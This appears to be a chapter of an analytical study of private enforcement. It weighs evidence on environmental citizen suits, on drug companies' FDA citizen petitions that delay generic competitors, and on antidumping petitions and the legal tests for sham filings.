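Greve's *The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law* (1990) argued that Congress had created an "environmentalist enforcement cartel". Citizen-suit laws officially offer no reward, but they allow environmental groups to obtain payments from alleged polluters in settlements. Greve reasoned that because hardly anyone else can make money by suing, the groups face little competition and choose cases for the money they bring in rather than the pollution they would stop. In Greve's view, the laws were probably meant to subsidise these groups, and Congress ignored more efficient forms of private enforcement because they would not have served that purpose.

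National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes a present-day version involving rainwater runoff from industrial sites in California. A few groups and even fewer law firms search a public state database for targets and send them 15 to 30 pages of largely standard allegations. The company then weighs the cost of settling against that of fighting a strict-liability claim. One aluminium manufacturer agreed to pay a little over $325,000. Of this, $185,500 went to the plaintiff's lawyers and other legal costs, $100,000 to environmental projects and $40,000 to the plaintiff group for monitoring compliance. Three other settlements in the article came to $312,000, $624,000 and $775,000. Companies often send the project money to an independent foundation, which has sometimes made grants to groups that bring such suits.

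The article advises operators of industrial sites, who receive these notices, and this may bias its account. It does acknowledge that some facilities need the pressure. Its breakdown of the aluminium settlement also omits the company's spending on its own drainage, the part most likely to have reduced pollution. But the mechanism it describes is plausible. If a company will pay to avoid defending a case, the filer gains *D* whether or not the case is good, and the lack of a bounty under the Act no longer screens out many weak cases.

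Defenders of citizen suits answer that legal fees are too small to support such a business. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found that environmental plaintiffs received fees in a small fraction of cases and that the typical award was shrinking. This is a weak reply to the complaint about California, because their fee data come almost entirely from suits against the federal government, and they assume that suits against companies follow the same pattern. Such data also omit private settlements reached before a suit.

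The record of who files supports Greve on one point, since even small groups can dominate a region. Three organisations took part in 86 percent of the sewage actions in California, and Gardner found that more than a third of all notices came from groups that had sent at least 50 in ten years. But Adelman and Reilly-Diakun see evidence against a cartel in a 2004 study by Kristi Smith, in which small citizen groups brought 60 percent of the suits and large ones only 12 percent.

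The sewage settlements have also moved far from what Congress wrote. Green Nylen and colleagues analysed the payment terms of 70 agreements. All of them covered the plaintiff's legal costs, and 61 percent included money for environmental projects or mitigation. Only three included civil penalties, which the Act sends to the Treasury.

Greve's further claim, that money leads groups to choose the wrong targets, has less support. The sewer systems that citizens pursued made up about 8 percent of California's total but accounted for 60 percent of reported spills and 43 percent of the volume spilled. These were large systems, which would report more spills even if they were well run, but they also had more spills per mile of pipe. In the 1980s, government officials gave similar evidence to the Environmental Law Institute, a research organisation that was studying citizen suits for the EPA. They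 said that many notices concerned violations that deserved action and had escaped the agency's attention, or that were suitable for enforcement but not a priority.

### Why competitors seldom sue

Companies that pay to treat their waste have a reason to sue rivals that don't, but the available counts don't show them using citizen suits this way often. In the Justice Department cases that Adelman and Reilly-Diakun could classify, environmental groups appeared as plaintiffs under the Clean Water Act 728 times and companies 74 times. Many corporate cases challenge a government decision, such as the terms of a permit. An earlier study by James May, which they summarise, found that groups other than environmental organisations brought 35 percent of citizen suits, but that figure combines companies with landowners, developers and states. Nobody has counted suits by competitors separately, so we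 can only infer that they are rare.

The design of the Act gives good reasons to expect it. A competitor that sues can't recover lost sales, and any penalty goes to the Treasury. More importantly, the rival keeps its permit and goes on producing while the case is pending, so *D* is small compared with what a drug maker gains by delaying a rival's approval. An injunction might eventually raise the rival's costs, but only to the level the law already required.

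Standing is a further obstacle, because courts require the plaintiff to have the kind of interest that the environmental law protects. In *Ashley Creek Phosphate v. Norton* (2005), a company with phosphate deposits in Utah sued under the National Environmental Policy Act to challenge the government's environmental review of phosphate mining in Idaho. A federal appeals court refused to hear the claim because the company's interest was purely economic. A competitor that used the same river might have standing, but it would probably have discharge reports of its own, which its rival could check for violations.

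### What happened to the pollution

The California sewage study comes closest to tracking the results of citizen enforcement. Since 2007 the state has required sewer operators to report every spill to a public database, so Green Nylen and colleagues could compare each system before and after citizens began an action against it. Spills per mile of pipe fell in 81 percent of the cases they could analyse. Spills that reached rivers, lakes or the sea became less frequent in 66 percent, and the volume spilled per person served fell in 69 percent.

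The improvement in these figures may not be entirely due to the suits, because spills also fell, on average, in systems that no citizen had pursued, though by less. California had introduced new rules on managing sewers at about the same time as the reporting requirement. Green Nylen and Kiparsky point out in *Of sewage spills and citizen suits* that the worst systems had the most room to improve under those rules and were also the most likely targets. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance. If a group acts after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better anyway. Green Nylen and Kiparsky consider their results consistent with the suits having helped but do not claim to have proved it.

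The settlements suggest that some of the effect was real. They commonly required operators to inspect, maintain and improve their pipes, whereas state enforcers often sought only a fine. The operators say they were already doing or planning much of this work, and Green Nylen and Kiparsky could not determine how many of the commitments were new.

There is stronger evidence that the presence of environmental groups affects compliance than that lawsuits do. Grant and Grooms (2017), in *Do Nonprofits Encourage Environmental Compliance?*, linked yearly records of inspections, violations and enforcement at industrial facilities to the nonprofit watershed groups nearby. Because such groups might form where pollution is already bad, the study used instrumental variables to estimate their effect. An earlier version of the work, in *Three Essays On Enforcement and Compliance with Water Regulation*,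 found that as the number of groups rose, the most serious category of discharge violations became less common, states carried out fewer inspections, and official sanctions did not change. It suggests that the groups influenced firms mainly by watching them, not through the regulator.

Fear of being sued may be part of that influence, but the groups also test water, talk to managers and attract publicity, and the data do not separate these effects. The drop in inspections seems to conflict with Langpap and Shimshack's finding that suits increase inspections. Both findings could be right if a suit draws inspectors to one plant while a group's general presence lets the state send them elsewhere. Fewer inspections could also mean that officials discover fewer violations, although firms must report their own discharges even without an inspection.

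Compliance is an imperfect measure of water quality. A permit violation may do no detectable harm, as the trial judge found in Laidlaw's case, and sewage spills are only one of many sources of pollution. Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, use water quality measurements from randomly chosen locations. They study pollution that crosses state lines, which the upstream state has little incentive to control, and present what they describe as the first evidence that nonprofits help make up for that lack of control. This evidence, too, reflects everything the groups do, not just their lawsuits. The claim that lawsuits in particular have made American rivers cleaner is still an inference, though a reasonable one, from the repairs that settlements require and the behaviour of firms that know someone is watching.

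## Did FDA citizen petitions protect patients or delay competitors?

A factory can keep running during a citizen suit, but a drug company can't sell a new product until the FDA approves it. Rival companies can object during that wait by filing a citizen petition with the FDA. They say their petitions protect patients, but critics accuse them of trying to protect their own sales.

### How a petition could hold up a generic drug

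A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine. Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, generic manufacturers have been able to rely on the brand company's safety and effectiveness studies instead of repeating them. They mainly have to show that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it in the same way.

Any interested person may petition the FDA to take or refrain from almost any action. A company that wants to keep a generic off the market often asks the FDA not to approve any copy of its drug until the copy's maker has done further testing. The FDA was always free to approve a generic while a petition against it was pending, but Carrier and Wander (2012), in *Citizen Petitions*, think it natural that an agency responsible for safety would hesitate to do so.

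The FDA also had to rule on the merits of every petition, which could occupy scientists from several disciplines as well as lawyers. Its rules called for a response within 180 days, but a letter saying it had not yet decided counted as a response. The FDA took 2,644 days to settle a petition that Aventis filed in 2003 about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. In 1999 the agency proposed separating petitions from generic approvals, but it withdrew the proposal in 2003.

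Even a short delay is valuable to the brand company. The first generic usually costs 5 to 25 percent less than the brand-name drug, and once six or more are on sale the price falls to about a quarter of the original. The brand company loses 45 to 90 percent of its market share within a year. Carrier and Wander quote an estimate that a petition about Ditropan XL, an incontinence drug, was worth $1.8 million a day for 13 months. The invented example above used a similar figure, $2 million a day.

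### Who filed, and how often the FDA agreed

Carrier and Wander searched the federal government's online archive for every petition filed from 2001 to 2010 about a human drug that was on the market or awaiting approval. They left out requests by generic companies for permission to submit a particular kind of application. Of the 258 petitions, brand companies filed 68 percent, generic companies 22 percent, and others, such as universities, doctors and hospitals, 10 percent. More than three-quarters of the brand companies' petitions targeted generics.

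The FDA denied 81 percent of the petitions on which it clearly ruled. That figure covers only 161 of the 258 petitions, because Carrier and Wander could not find a ruling on 81 and counted another 16 as truly mixed. It also depends on their judgement, because the FDA often "grants" part of a petition by agreeing to require a test that it already requires. They separately assessed 51 partly granted petitions, agreed about 47 of them, and classed 23 as denials in substance and 12 as grants. Without these classifications the denial rate would have been 85 percent, so their reading slightly favoured the petitioners.

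| Filer and target | Granted | Denied | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand company against a generic | 18 | 74 | 20% |
| Brand company against another brand | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Brand company, target unclear | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| Generic company | 8 | 21 | 28% |
| Universities, doctors and others | 1 | 13 | 7% |

In these figures, universities, doctors and other outsiders succeeded less often than brand companies, although the filing rule implies that the FDA should reject competitors' petitions more often than those of people who gain nothing from delay. (The last row is Carrier and Wander's totals minus the other rows; they themselves report that outsiders won nothing.) However, the numbers are small, and a doctor may know less than a drug company about which tests the FDA already requires.

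Carrier and Minniti (2016) studied petitions filed from 2011 to 2015 under section 505(q), the part of the drug law that has covered petitions about pending generic drug applications since 2007. Brand-name drug companies filed 92 percent of them. The FDA denied 92 percent of the petitions, and 98 percent of those filed within six months of the expiry of a patent or other exclusive right (Carrier, *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, 2018).

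FDA's own count looks less lopsided. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists 72 denials, 3 grants, 26 partial grants and 4 withdrawals for fiscal years 2011 to 2015. Outright grants were rare in both counts, but the denial rate depends heavily on how one classifies partial grants.

### What a denial proves

The FDA has had a fixed deadline since 2007 for petitions about pending generics, and it sometimes meets it by denying a request without commenting on its substance. The agency counts these as denials in its annual report, so a denial does not always mean that it examined a concern and found nothing in it. The FDA has also complained that petitioners offer theoretical arguments without knowing what data the generic company submitted. Such petitions are weak, but they may be sincere, because a company could ask in good faith for a test that its rival has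 already done.

Some petitions changed what the FDA required. Salix Pharmaceuticals asked the agency to require extra tests on generic versions of Colazal, its drug for ulcerative colitis. The FDA rejected most of the tests but agreed that, because Colazal's label had changed, generic companies needed an additional study of how the body absorbs their copies with and without food. The requirement applied to Roxane Laboratories, which made the first generic version of Colazal that the FDA approved. The study gave patients some assurance that the copy would work like the original, although nobody has shown that it prevented an injury. Such cases seem to have been uncommon. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office, told the Senate in 2006 that very few petitions about generics had contained data or analysis that significantly altered the agency's policies.

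The dispute over the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL shows how hard it can be to tell honest petitions from dishonest ones. In November 2005 the FDA tentatively approved a generic version by Anchen Pharmaceuticals, which could not yet go on sale because Biovail, the maker of Wellbutrin XL, had sued for patent infringement. A month later Biovail petitioned the FDA to require more studies of all generic versions. On 1 August 2006 a court removed the legal barrier by ruling that Anchen had not infringed the patent. The FDA answered the petition on 14 December and approved Anchen's version the same day. The only requests it granted were for information it already required. Because the FDA had tentatively approved the drug before the petition arrived, the case is unusually good evidence that a petition delayed a generic drug, in this instance by about four and a half months.

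Biovail denied trying to block competition. California Healthline's *Use of Citizen Petitions Questioned* reported that the company had concerns about the safety and bioequivalence of a version of Wellbutrin XL that Impax wanted to sell, and that Impax called the petition a sham. In October 2012 the FDA announced that Impax's 300 mg tablet was not equivalent to Wellbutrin XL, and the product left the market. The FDA had approved that strength based on tests of the 150 mg tablet. Biovail's requests concerned seizures, alcohol and an older version of the drug, so granting them might not have exposed the fault. Still, a company with a strong financial motive for delay had raised doubts about a product that turned out to be defective.

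### When companies filed

Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi report in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition* that a witness sympathetic to the drug industry told a House subcommittee in July 2017 that complaints about petitions were "anecdote and rhetoric". Their article summarises a larger study that tried to settle the matter by looking at when companies filed petitions. A company that sincerely believes a generic is unsafe should object soon after it learns of the problem, while a company that wants delay should wait until approval is near, because an early petition would only run in parallel with the rest of the FDA's review.

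Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues collected 1,790 petitions on all subjects from 2000 to 2012 for *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017). They read the possible candidates and found 249 that could delay a generic drug, regardless of merit. They then matched each one with the generic application it most threatened, usually the first to be filed. The FDA does not routinely publish filing dates, so they estimated many from the order of application numbers. They could measure the time between petition and approval in 158 cases.

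Of those 158 petitions, 33 came within six months of the generic's approval, more than in any other six-month band. The applications took a little over four years on average, so this looks like a late rush. But the average petition arrived only 57 percent of the way through the life of the application, and the overall spread did not differ significantly from an even one. Feldman and colleagues argue that an even spread is still suspicious, because many petitions concern apparent flaws in the application that a rival should have raised early.

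The sample may overstate the critics' case because it consists almost entirely of generics that the FDA eventually approved. A petition that persuaded the agency to refuse a generic would not appear in it. The sample also excludes safety petitions from advocacy groups, so it has no disinterested filers to compare with the companies.

The strategic motive is easier to see in individual cases. In November 2007 Mutual Pharmaceutical, which already sold a generic version of the blood-pressure drug felodipine, petitioned the FDA while Mylan was awaiting approval for its own generic. Mutual suggested that juice from Seville oranges might affect the drug. It certified that it had learned of the study behind this claim that month, although the study had appeared in 2001. The FDA searched its records, found no reported interaction between Seville oranges and any drug, and rejected the safety claim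 on the day it approved Mylan's version.

In 2006, Mylan complained to the Senate about petitions that delayed generics. In 2015, when it was selling the EpiPen, an emergency injector for allergic reactions, it petitioned against Teva's generic version. Teva had applied for approval in 2008 and handed over detailed descriptions of its product during a lawsuit in 2010. Carrier thinks Mylan had very likely known of the basis for its petition for more than four years.

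### What the Ambien figure measures

Delay is harder to measure than timing. The FDA often denies a petition and approves the generic on the same day, which suggests that the approval was waiting for the petition decision. Carrier describes another possibility, that the FDA decides to deny the petition earlier but withholds the decision until the generic is ready. In that case, the petition has not delayed the drug. A company can challenge a petition ruling in court immediately, but it has less reason to do so if the generic is about to go on sale.

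The best-known figure for delay concerns the insomnia drug Ambien. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) reported that petitions delayed generic versions for 1,225 days, during which the manufacturer, Sanofi, made $3.1 billion in sales. The numbers come from Carrier and Wander, who write in their summary that the delay came "at a cost of $3.1 billion".

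Their detailed account of Ambien CR, a controlled-release version of the drug, supports a more modest claim. Sanofi filed its petition on 7 June 2007 and the FDA answered on 13 October 2010, so the petition was pending for 1,225 days. Anchen had applied to sell a generic only 17 months before the petition arrived. Applications in Feldman and colleagues' sample took more than four years on average, so Anchen's was probably far from approval in June 2007. The FDA took another two months after answering the petition to approve the generic, which suggests that the petition was not the only cause of delay.

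The $3.1 billion is Sanofi's total sales of the drug while the petition was pending. If a generic had been available, patients and insurers would still have paid for sleeping pills, but at a lower price. The $600 million that Carrier and Wander give as the cost of the Wellbutrin XL delay has the same problem. Elsewhere they cite a cost to consumers of $37 million a month, which would make the total about $160 million. These figures overstate what the petitions cost the public, though that cost may well have been large.

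Feldman (2020) made a more careful estimate in *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour “Citizen Petitions”*. From the 249 petitions, Feldman selected four that companies had filed within six months of a generic's approval. In all four cases, approval came no later than the next business day after the FDA's denial, and sales of the generic began within a week. The four petitions accounted for 521 days of delay and cost society $1.9 billion, or about $3.6 million a day. Government insurance programmes paid roughly $782 million of the total.

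Feldman thinks this estimate is too low because it leaves out petitions that were only one of several delaying tactics. It could also be too high for the four it includes. The strict criteria show that each generic was ready when the FDA denied the petition, but not that it was ready when the petition arrived. Carrier's second explanation could also account for the same-day approvals.

### What Congress changed in 2007

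Under section 505(q), which took effect in September 2007, the FDA may not delay a generic's approval because of a petition unless it determines that a delay is necessary to protect public health. Since 2008, the law has also required the agency to consider the petition "separate and apart" from the application. The agency must give its final answer to the petition within 150 days (originally 180), and it can't extend that deadline even if the petitioner agrees.

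The section also requires petitioners to certify that they have disclosed unfavourable information, to state when they first learned of the problem, and to name whoever is paying for the petition. The FDA may deny a petition summarily if its primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

If the reform had worked as intended, strategic filings should have dropped quickly, but they did not. Carrier and Wander counted an average of 27 petitions a year in 2005 to 2007 and 34 a year in 2008 to 2010. In their complete count, brand companies' petitions against generics rose by a third, from 45 to 60. They also report a 68 percent rise, but only among petitions for which they found a ruling. Some increase might have happened anyway, since many valuable patents were close to expiring.

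Feldman and colleagues found that 56 percent of petitions after the reform came within 18 months of the generic's approval, compared with 41 percent before it. They take this as a sign that late filing continued and perhaps got worse. They acknowledge that the FDA's deadline for answering petitions could explain part of the change. If the FDA holds an approval until it has answered the petition, a faster answer shortens the time between filing and approval, even when companies file at the same stage as before.

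The FDA's reports to Congress show much less delay, with only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015 and none in fiscal year 2023. But the agency does not count a delay if it answers the petition by the deadline, so a generic that was ready on the day a petition arrived could wait almost 150 days without appearing in the figures. The FDA also does not count a delay if the generic is still not ready at the deadline, even though the petition may have taken reviewers away from the application.

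By fiscal year 2014 the FDA had never used its power of summary denial, and called the standard "extremely difficult to meet". Officials can't infer a company's purpose from a petition about drug safety, and they are reluctant to dismiss a plausible safety concern without studying it. Companies could also file one petition after another about the same drug, each with its own deadline.

### Why petitions became rare

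Petitions under section 505(q) have since become rare. The FDA resolved 28 in fiscal year 2017 and three in fiscal year 2023. In fiscal year 2023 it also received four petitions and approved 782 generics. As of July 2026, the latest report listed in the FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* was still the one for that year, so the more recent trend is unclear.

The FDA thinks its 2019 guidance may have contributed to the fall. In it, the agency explains how it will judge whether a company filed a petition mainly to cause delay, and warns that it intends to refer such cases to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. This threat makes strategic petitions riskier without affecting honest ones much. However, the FDA identified no petitions filed mainly for delay in fiscal year 2023.

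The guidance also changed which petitions fall under section 505(q). Pink Sheet's *US FDA Changing View Of Citizen Petition Response Time* explained that the FDA would align petition deadlines with its target dates for deciding on applications, which could reduce the number of petitions needing an answer within 150 days. Some of the apparent fall may therefore reflect petitions that companies still file but the FDA no longer counts under that section.

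The FDA has met the deadline partly by taking staff away from other work, including other citizen petitions. It points out that the law gives petitions about pending generics priority even over matters that raise important safety concerns. A duty to respond quickly limits how long one company can delay another, but it can also put the company's petition ahead of a doctor's.

### Sham petitions and the right to petition

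Companies harmed by a petition can sue under antitrust law, but the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that companies do not break antitrust law by seeking government action, even if they hope to hurt competitors, unless the petition is a sham. *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) set a two-part test for sham lawsuits, which courts have also applied to agency petitions. To count as a sham, the filing must be so baseless that nobody could reasonably expect it to succeed, and the filer must have wanted to harm a competitor through the process rather than its outcome.

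The second part of the test covers companies that file to obtain *D*, the gain from the investigation effect. The first part limits liability to petitions whose chance of success, *q*, is close to zero. A company could therefore file a petition with a 5 percent chance of success purely for delay and still avoid liability. Partial grants also help such companies, because even a grant with no substance lets them argue that their petition had some basis.

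The FTC brought its first case over citizen petitions in February 2017, against Shire ViroPharma. It alleged that ViroPharma had made 43 submissions to the FDA, 24 of them connected with a single petition, to protect its gastrointestinal drug Vancocin. According to the complaint, the filings lacked supporting clinical data and cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. The courts never decided whether the filings were a sham. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019 because the FTC had sued under a statute that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. ViroPharma had stopped years earlier. The court read the present tense much as the Supreme Court had in *Gwaltney*.

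Carrier would require a company to petition within one year of learning of a problem, with exceptions for unusual circumstances. The FDA would check timing instead of motive, which is far harder to determine. Carrier argues that the limit would be constitutional because it would apply regardless of a petition's content and leave companies free to petition on time. It would have caught Mutual's orange-juice petition if the FDA could prove when Mutual had first read the study. The limit's weakness is that a late petition may still concern a real danger.

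Congress has been considering a different change. The Senate HELP Committee's *Ensuring Timely Access to Generics Act of 2025 Section by Section* describes a bill that would let the FDA deny a petition if its primary purpose was delay or if it raised no valid issue, instead of having to establish both. On 22 July 2026, the committee, which handles health legislation, approved the same language as part of a bill on insulin costs, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026). Under this language, the FDA could reject a baseless petition without proving a motive. It could also reject a petition that raised a valid concern if the petition's primary purpose was delay, and patients would then depend on the agency to investigate the concern on its own initiative.

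## Do antidumping petitions uncover unfair trade or harass rivals?

Anyone can petition the FDA, but most petitions about drugs came from companies with a rival to delay. Congress intended antidumping petitions to come from competitors. On 15 October 2026, for example, two steel-pipe makers, Tenaris USA and Vallourec Star, joined the steelworkers' union in asking for duties on seamless pipe from Georgia and India, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. If they succeed, importers will pay more to bring in that pipe, and the petitioners will face less competition.

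The government seldom starts a case itself. In fiscal years 2011 to 2021, it received 585 petitions and opened two investigations on its own initiative, according to *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. These figures include petitions against foreign subsidies, which follow nearly the same procedure.

### From petition to duty

To measure dumping, the Commerce Department compares the American price with a fair value, which is usually the price the exporter charges in its own country. If it can't use that price, it may use the exporter's price in a third country or add up the exporter's costs and an amount for profit. The difference between the American price and fair value is the dumping margin, which sets the rate of the duty.

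Petitioners file with the Commerce Department and the US International Trade Commission at the same time. Commerce has 20 days to check the evidence and confirm that enough of the industry supports the petition. The Trade Commission then has until about 45 days after the filing to decide whether there is a "reasonable indication" that the imports have injured an American industry or threaten to. If it finds none, the case ends.

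About five months after the filing, Commerce makes a preliminary finding on dumping. If it finds dumping, importers must start paying deposits at the estimated margin. If not, the investigation continues without deposits. Commerce then makes a final finding on dumping and the Trade Commission a final finding on injury, usually within 12 to 18 months of the start. If both findings favor the petitioners, Commerce orders customs officers to collect the duty. Otherwise, importers get any deposits back with interest. The agencies must review each order within five years and can then keep it in force.

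Dumping alone is not enough for a duty. In 2019, Commerce found that Israeli companies had sold subsidised magnesium in the United States at less than fair value. The US International Trade Commission found that the imports had not injured American producers, so nobody had to pay a duty (USITC, 2019).

### How an investigation reduces imports

Staiger and Wolak (1994), in *Measuring Industry-Specific Protection*, estimated how much petitioners gain from the investigation itself. They combined the dates and results of antidumping cases from 1980 to 1985 with yearly figures on imports and output for 338 manufacturing industries. They modelled the decision to file together with its effects because industries that file tend to differ from those that don't.

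Imports rose slightly after a petition, probably because buyers stocked up. They fell once Commerce made a preliminary finding of dumping, by about as much as they would under a final duty. Over the whole investigation, petitioners got roughly half the relief from imports that duties imposed on the day of filing would have given them. This means imports fell by about half as much as they would under a duty, which is much less than the 50 percent drop that others have since cited from this result.

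Deposits explain most of the fall in imports. An importer who buys after the preliminary finding may owe a duty and won't know the exact amount until later. The exporter can reduce that duty by raising its American price, but imports fall either way.

This changes the filing rule. A generic drug could wait for months behind a petition that everyone knew was hopeless, so *D* didn't depend on *q*. An importer who thinks a petition is hopeless has little reason to stop buying. If *d* is what the investigation effect would be worth when a duty looks certain, the filer's gain from it is closer to *qd*, and the condition for filing becomes

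*q(W + d) > c*

Under this version, a petition with no chance of success is worth nothing. Staiger and Wolak describe an exception in which even a weak petition may discourage a foreign company from competing hard, because cutting its prices during the investigation makes a finding against it more likely.

They looked for industries that filed to gain from the process itself, which they call "process filers". Since nobody can observe a filer's motive, they estimated its probability from characteristics such as union membership, employment and the share of imports in the market. About 10 of the 338 industries seemed to be process filers, led by steel mills and makers of cars and car parts. Petitions from the other industries were five and a half times as likely to end in duties, which fits the prediction that process filers bring weaker cases. But steel companies withdrew many petitions in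 those years, which lowers their rate of duties without showing that their cases were weak.

Cost helps explain why more industries didn't do the same. A petition could easily cost $500,000 or more, and without a final duty the protection lasted only about a year. Some companies still found this worthwhile. Staiger and Wolak cite a trade lawyer who told *The Economist* in 1992 that $400,000 was "money well spent, even without a final ruling" for a struggling steel mill.

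Investigations accounted for a small part of the law's total effect on imports. Staiger and Wolak roughly estimate that investigations reduced imports across the sample by 0.26 percent over the six years, while duties and exporters' agreements with the government to stop dumping together reduced them by 4.37 percent.

Other researchers have found less consistent effects. A 1995 Trade Commission study found that imports fell significantly during the investigation for three of eight products. A study of 41 product categories could not establish that investigations raised prices. But researchers who looked at share prices found that investors expected American companies to gain from an investigation even when it ended without duties.

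### Did petitioners use withdrawals to fix prices?

Petitioners can drop a case before the final decision. Prusa (1992) pointed out in *Why Are So Many Antidumping Petitions Withdrawn* that only a third of cases ended in duties and that nearly as many ended because the petitioners withdrew or the parties stopped voluntarily. The cases that ended in these other ways appeared to reduce trade at least as much as duties did.

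Prusa suspected that the two sides were making deals. A duty makes imports more expensive, but the government keeps the money. If the foreign companies raise their prices instead, they keep the extra money, and the American companies still face less competition. Prusa concluded that even petitions with little chance of success, which the article calls "nuisance" suits, could bring large gains to both sides at the expense of American buyers.

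Taken literally, this model implies that petitioners should withdraw every case. *Antidumping law as a collusive device* (Zanardi 2004) added the cost of coordinating a deal and each side's bargaining power, so that only some cases end in withdrawal. The pattern of withdrawals in American cases from 1980 to 1997 was consistent with the revised model. This is indirect evidence of collusion, because it concerns withdrawals, not prices.

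*The economic effects of withdrawn antidumping investigations* (Taylor 2004) examines the prices. Earlier research had often grouped private withdrawals with cases that ended in an official agreement to limit imports, and those agreements reduced trade. Taylor, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, kept only the 21 withdrawn cases from 1990 to 1997 that ended without such an agreement. The 2001 working version compares monthly imports in the year before each petition with those in the year after its withdrawal.

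If the companies had colluded, prices should have risen or quantities fallen. Instead, the value of the imports rose by 21 percent on average. In the 16 cases with separate data on price and quantity, quantity rose by 30 percent and price fell by 10 percent. Only two cases, steel wire rod from Belgium and long-life milk from Canada, looked like possible collusion after Taylor controlled for other influences on supply and demand. Thirteen of the 21 petitions lasted no more than two months, which left little time to negotiate. Taylor thinks petitioners more often withdrew because they could see they were going to lose.

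Taylor also disputes Prusa's view that such deals were legal. The First Amendment protects American companies when they cooperate to prepare a petition, but not when they privately agree with foreign companies on prices or quantities. In the 1970s the Justice Department took American mink farmers to court for agreeing to drop their campaign for import relief in return for fixing prices with foreign competitors.

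Taylor has stronger evidence on what private withdrawals did in the 1990s, although 21 cases are too few to rule out occasional collusion. That evidence doesn't show that Prusa was wrong about the early 1980s, but Staiger and Wolak also found no significant effect of withdrawals on imports in that period. The question matters less today because petitioners withdrew only five of the 585 petitions that GAO counted.

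The clearest example of collusion involved petitions that succeeded. In 1989 the largest American producers of ferrosilicon, an industrial metal, formed a cartel, set a price and cut capacity. They used their falling sales as evidence of injury, and by 1993 had won duties against five foreign competitors. When Brazilian producers began exporting to the United States, the cartel invited them to join. They didn't accept, and the Americans won duties against them too. Courts later found members of the cartel guilty in criminal and civil cases.

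### Why most petitions succeed

Three-quarters of the petitions in GAO's data that reached a result by May 2022 ended in duties.

| What happened to petitions filed in fiscal years 2011–2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Commerce refused to investigate | 0 |
| Trade Commission ended the case at the preliminary stage | 19 |
| Commerce's final finding was negative | 25 |
| Trade Commission ended the case at the final stage | 87 |
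| Petitioner withdrew | 5 |
| Exporters reached an agreement with Commerce | 2 |
| Duties | 430 |
| Still pending | 17 |

By comparison, the FDA denied most of the petitions it ruled on, and experienced environmental groups won about half of their suits. The antidumping rate ranged from 47 percent of the petitions filed in 2013 to 93 percent of those filed in 2020. Companies often file several petitions about one product on the same day, so a few large cases can move the average.

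Competitors who file antidumping petitions usually win, although the filing rule suggested that agencies would reject many petitions from competitors who gain from an investigation. One reason is that petitions are expensive and the largest reward, a duty that can last for years, comes only with success. This discourages weak petitions, but the legal test also makes winning easy.

The Commerce Department almost always finds dumping. *The Growing Problem of Antidumping Protection* (Prusa 2005) reports that about 98 percent of American findings on dumping over 25 years were affirmative. In GAO's more recent data, which include subsidy cases, about 95 percent of Commerce's final findings were affirmative.

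Prusa explains that the legal definition of dumping covers much ordinary business. Companies commonly charge different prices in different markets, and antitrust law doesn't forbid this in itself. To decide whether a company is trying to drive out its rivals, antitrust authorities check whether it charges less than the extra cost of making the goods. Under antidumping law, a price can be unfair if it doesn't cover all the company's costs plus a profit. Prusa argues that by this standard, any American company that lost money would be guilty of dumping at home.

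A company can even be guilty of dumping when it charges more in the United States than in its own country. Robert Litan, in a comment published with Staiger and Wolak's article, explained that Commerce generally had to ignore home sales below the average cost of production. Suppose a foreign company's product costs $9 to make. At home it sells half its output at $8 and half at $12, for an average of $10, and it charges Americans $11. If Commerce drops the $8 sales, the fair value becomes $12 and the company has a dumping margin of $1. (These figures are invented, but Prusa cites a similar calculation, in which a company that charged almost 14 percent more abroad than at home still had a margin of over 7 percent.)

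A successful petition therefore shows that the imports met the legal definition, but not that the foreign company did anything most people would consider unfair or that the petitioner filed in good faith. A regulator that judged filers by their success rates would trust American steel companies far more than drug companies, even though much of the difference in those rates comes from the laws they file under.

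The injury test stops more petitions. The Trade Commission ended 106 cases in GAO's data, against 25 for Commerce. Even so, the test is not a high bar, since the law defines material injury as "harm which is not inconsequential, immaterial or unimportant". Litan complained that commissioners tended to help any industry that was doing badly, whether or not dumping had contributed much to its problems. Trade Commission officials told GAO they also consider other causes, including changes in demand or technology, competition between American producers and poor management.

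Neither agency has to consider whether a duty would do more harm than good. American companies that buy imported steel can give evidence about the market, but the Trade Commission can't reject a petition because a duty would hurt them. The European Union, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have some form of public interest test. American officials have opposed making such a test compulsory internationally, partly because they think it would bring politics into the decision. They also argue that cheap imports can eventually harm the public if the exporter gains a monopoly and raises its prices.

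### Can the agencies recognise a petition without merit?

Senator Mike Lee requested GAO's report after complaints that companies sometimes file meritless petitions to obstruct competition. The report identified several safeguards. Petitioners must certify that their facts are accurate and can face criminal penalties for deliberate lies. Once an investigation starts, both agencies collect their own data from producers, importers and buyers. Opponents can see and challenge most of the evidence. A petition can also run to thousands of pages, which may discourage frivolous filings.

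GAO concluded that these features may reduce the risk of such petitions, but it didn't re-examine any petitions to see how many lacked merit. We also can't infer much from the fact that Commerce refused none of the 585. Officials said they had declined only one petition in 20 years, mainly because staff advise companies on their drafts and point out what is missing. That would keep out incomplete petitions, but a company with a strategic motive and good lawyers can use the same advice to complete its petition.

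Officials could not recall a petition that contained demonstrably false information, but accurate figures can still mislead. The ferrosilicon producers' sales had fallen, for example, but the agencies also needed to know that the producers had cut their own capacity.

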